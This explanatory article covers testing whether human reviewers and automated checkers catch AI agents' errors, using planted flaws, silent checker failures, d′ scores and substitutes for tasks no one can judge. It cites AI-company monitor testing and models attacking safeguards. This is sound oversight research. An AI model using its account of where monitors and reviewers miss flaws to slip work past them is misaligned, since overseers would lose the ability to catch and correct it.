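Screeners' scores on the fake images predicted how well they caught real prohibited items. In 1,184 covert tests, people tried to carry such items through in their bags. For each standard deviation increase in a screener's score on the fakes, the odds of catching the real item rose by nearly half. But screeners caught only 79 percent of the real items, a lower rate than for the fakes. Some of the fakes are easy to recognise, and in an earlier study screeners thought about a third of such images looked unrealistic.

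The airport's experience suggests that the wholesaler should use the manager's score to compare, for example, this year with last year, and not as an estimate of the share of real errors the manager will catch. The wholesaler has one advantage over the airport, whose system could not separate false alarms from justified searches, such as those of bags with too much liquid. Buser and colleagues therefore could not calculate d′.

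AI companies seem to have done less than airports to test their human reviewers. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) report in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that their employer, the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, has planted failures to test automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI. They know of no published test of the people who review what those monitors flag. At Anthropic, the monitors flag about 100,000 records of AI activity a week, and people read about 50 of them.

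Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws across all AI activity and counting those that get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. Testing the reviewers alone would miss failures by the monitors. If the monitors sent the reviewers only half of the planted flaws, even perfect reviewers would catch no more than half. Pistillo and colleagues also suggest giving senior staff flawed AI proposals for major decisions, such as whether to release a model, and counting how many they reject. They caution that such tests probably overstate real detection, because people behave differently when they suspect a test.

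### Make the checker fail silently

The manager usually works with the automated checker, so the owner runs two more four-week rounds with new planted errors. In one, the checker works normally. In the other, the software supplier, without telling the manager, makes it give every entry a low risk score. The accountant runs a working copy of the checker in the background so the company still catches real errors before Friday.

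| | Planted errors caught | Sound entries flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager alone | 36 of 50 | 16 of 200 | 1.99 |
| Checker alone, on the same entries | 40 of 50 | 10 of 200 | 2.49 |
| Manager with working checker | 42 of 50 | 8 of 200 | 2.75 |
| Manager with failed checker | 14 of 50 | 8 of 200 | 1.17 |

Gan and Gan's model can be used to test whether the manager makes full use of the checker. It adds the squares of their separate d′ values, so if their evidence is independent, together they should reach a d′ of about √(1.99² + 2.49²) ≈ 3.2. They reach only 2.75, so either they notice some of the same things or the manager defers to the checker when they disagree.

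The last row makes deference a more likely explanation. The manager does worse with a failed checker than with no checker, presumably because a low risk score is a reason to stop looking. This is automation bias, and the manager's score with the working checker did not show how severe the bias was.

The checker normally gives about 20 entries a week a high score. It had given none for a month, but nobody reported that it had failed. With an automatic alert when the weekly count falls below five, the owner could detect this failure without knowing any accounting. The alert would not detect a loss of accuracy limited to, say, invoices from a new foreign supplier. Gan and Gan recommend regularly testing the checker by itself on new cases from current work, which could reveal such a decline.

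A recent experiment suggests that the manager's result is realistic. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people who knew some Python supervised an AI coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automated checks did not catch. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 cases. The success rate rose with programming skill, from 17 percent among the six beginners to 57 percent among the seven advanced programmers.

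One of these tasks involved a billing program that ignored refunds. A participant could expose the defect by entering a charge and an equal refund and seeing whether the balance came to zero. Participants nearly always checked more than they were required to, but often they only reran the example they had been given or asked the agent to check its own work.

The owner should not rely on how confident the manager feels. When participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment left a defect in place, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 percent of cases. A better display may not make the manager more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a redesigned view of an agent's work helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

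### Test again later

A year later, the owner repeats the round without the checker. The manager now catches 28 of 50 planted errors, down from 36, and again wrongly flags 16 of 200 sound entries, so d′ falls from 1.99 to 1.56. The manager's skill may have faded, but chance would produce a difference this large about one time in six even if it had not changed. To detect a gradual decline, the owner would need more planted errors or several years of results. A company with many overseers could pool their scores.

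Each test has to use new errors, or the manager may remember the old ones. Taking the test can also improve later scores. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results halfway through, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28 to 51 percent. The rise is encouraging if the purpose is training, but it may be partly because participants then knew there were hidden defects to find.

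The timing of a test can also affect its result. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a task without errors came in between. The second figure is weak evidence because it comes from only six people. Still, a test held the week after a scandal over a double payment would probably show the manager at their most alert.

The owner should also record how many entries the manager has done by hand since the last test. Without that record, the owner could not tell from a lower score whether the manager needs more practice or the existing practice isn't working.

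### When nobody knows the right answer

Suppose the agent also sets credit limits for the wholesaler's customers. It combines thousands of signals and predicts defaults better than any credit analyst the company could hire. To plant an error, somebody has to know that the original limit was right and the altered one wrong, but nobody can say whether a particular shop should have £20,000 of credit or £35,000. Gan and Gan acknowledge that their framework does not cover errors that humans cannot evaluate.

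The owner could use three substitutes:

| Substitute | For credit limits | What it fails to show |
|---|---|---|
| An easier version of the task | Plant errors in simple cases that an analyst can judge | Whether the manager would notice faults in the cases that need the AI |
| Known answers, withheld | Have the agent make predictions from old records, and ask the manager which are wrong | Whether the result carries over to new conditions, or to questions nobody has ever answered |
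| Outcomes that arrive later | Wait a year and see who paid | Whether the manager could have stopped a bad decision in time |

Withheld answers are probably the most useful, because they let the owner calculate the manager's d′ on the real task. Sandwiching experiments similarly hold back the experts' answers until the non-experts have finished. But the agent may have learned about some old bankruptcies in training, which would make its predictions unusually good. The company also has no outcomes for customers it refused, so it cannot test whether limits were too low.

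Later outcomes reflect luck as well as error. If the agent correctly gives each of 100 customers a 3 percent risk of not paying, about three of them will not pay, and those three decisions will look like mistakes. The credit limits also affect the outcomes, since losing credit may cause a shop to fail.

The owner can plant some faults without knowing the right answer, for example by swapping two customers' payment records. Whatever the correct limits are, the agent should not base them on another customer's history. If the manager approves the results, the company learns that the manager doesn't catch corrupted data. If the manager catches the swap, the test still doesn't show whether they would catch poor judgment based on correct data.

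Another AI could supply errors that are harder to catch. Researchers already test safeguards against misbehaving AI by having models attack the safeguards, and Gan and Gan point out that these attacks can serve as planted errors. The researchers know which outputs the attacker tampered with, even if they could not have produced the work themselves. However, the overseer's score would cover only the kinds of attack this model tried, and a more capable system might use others.

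### What to do after a failed test

Suppose that, in the test with withheld answers, the manager flags 10 of 40 wrong credit predictions and 40 of 160 right ones. Both rates are 25 percent, so d′ is 0 and the manager does no better than guessing. The owner has a different result for each part of the agent's work.

The manager works as a safeguard for payments, at least when the checker isn't misleading. The owner gives the manager access to bulk payments and has the checker hide its risk scores until the manager has looked at an entry. This should make the manager defer less to the checker, but the owner has to run the silent-failure test again to find out whether it does.

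For tax, the owner could narrow the agent's task so that it records invoices but no longer prepares the return. Or the company could pay the accountant to review every return and answer urgent calls within a day. In that case, the accountant should also take a planted-error test, with errors written by somebody else. The company could also train the manager in sales tax, but it should not assume the training has worked until the manager passes a new test.

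For credit limits, no training or hiring would help, so the owner should stop counting the manager as a safeguard. The company should remove "human review" from its list of controls and from anything it tells its bank or insurer. The manager can still look at the limits and may know, for example, that a customer's shop has just burned down. But the protection has to come from another measure, such as a cap on the total credit the agent can grant or a week's delay before a large increase takes effect. Gan and Gan note that an organisation may need little or no human skill in reserve if it can safely delay a decision, suspend the service or use another adequate check.
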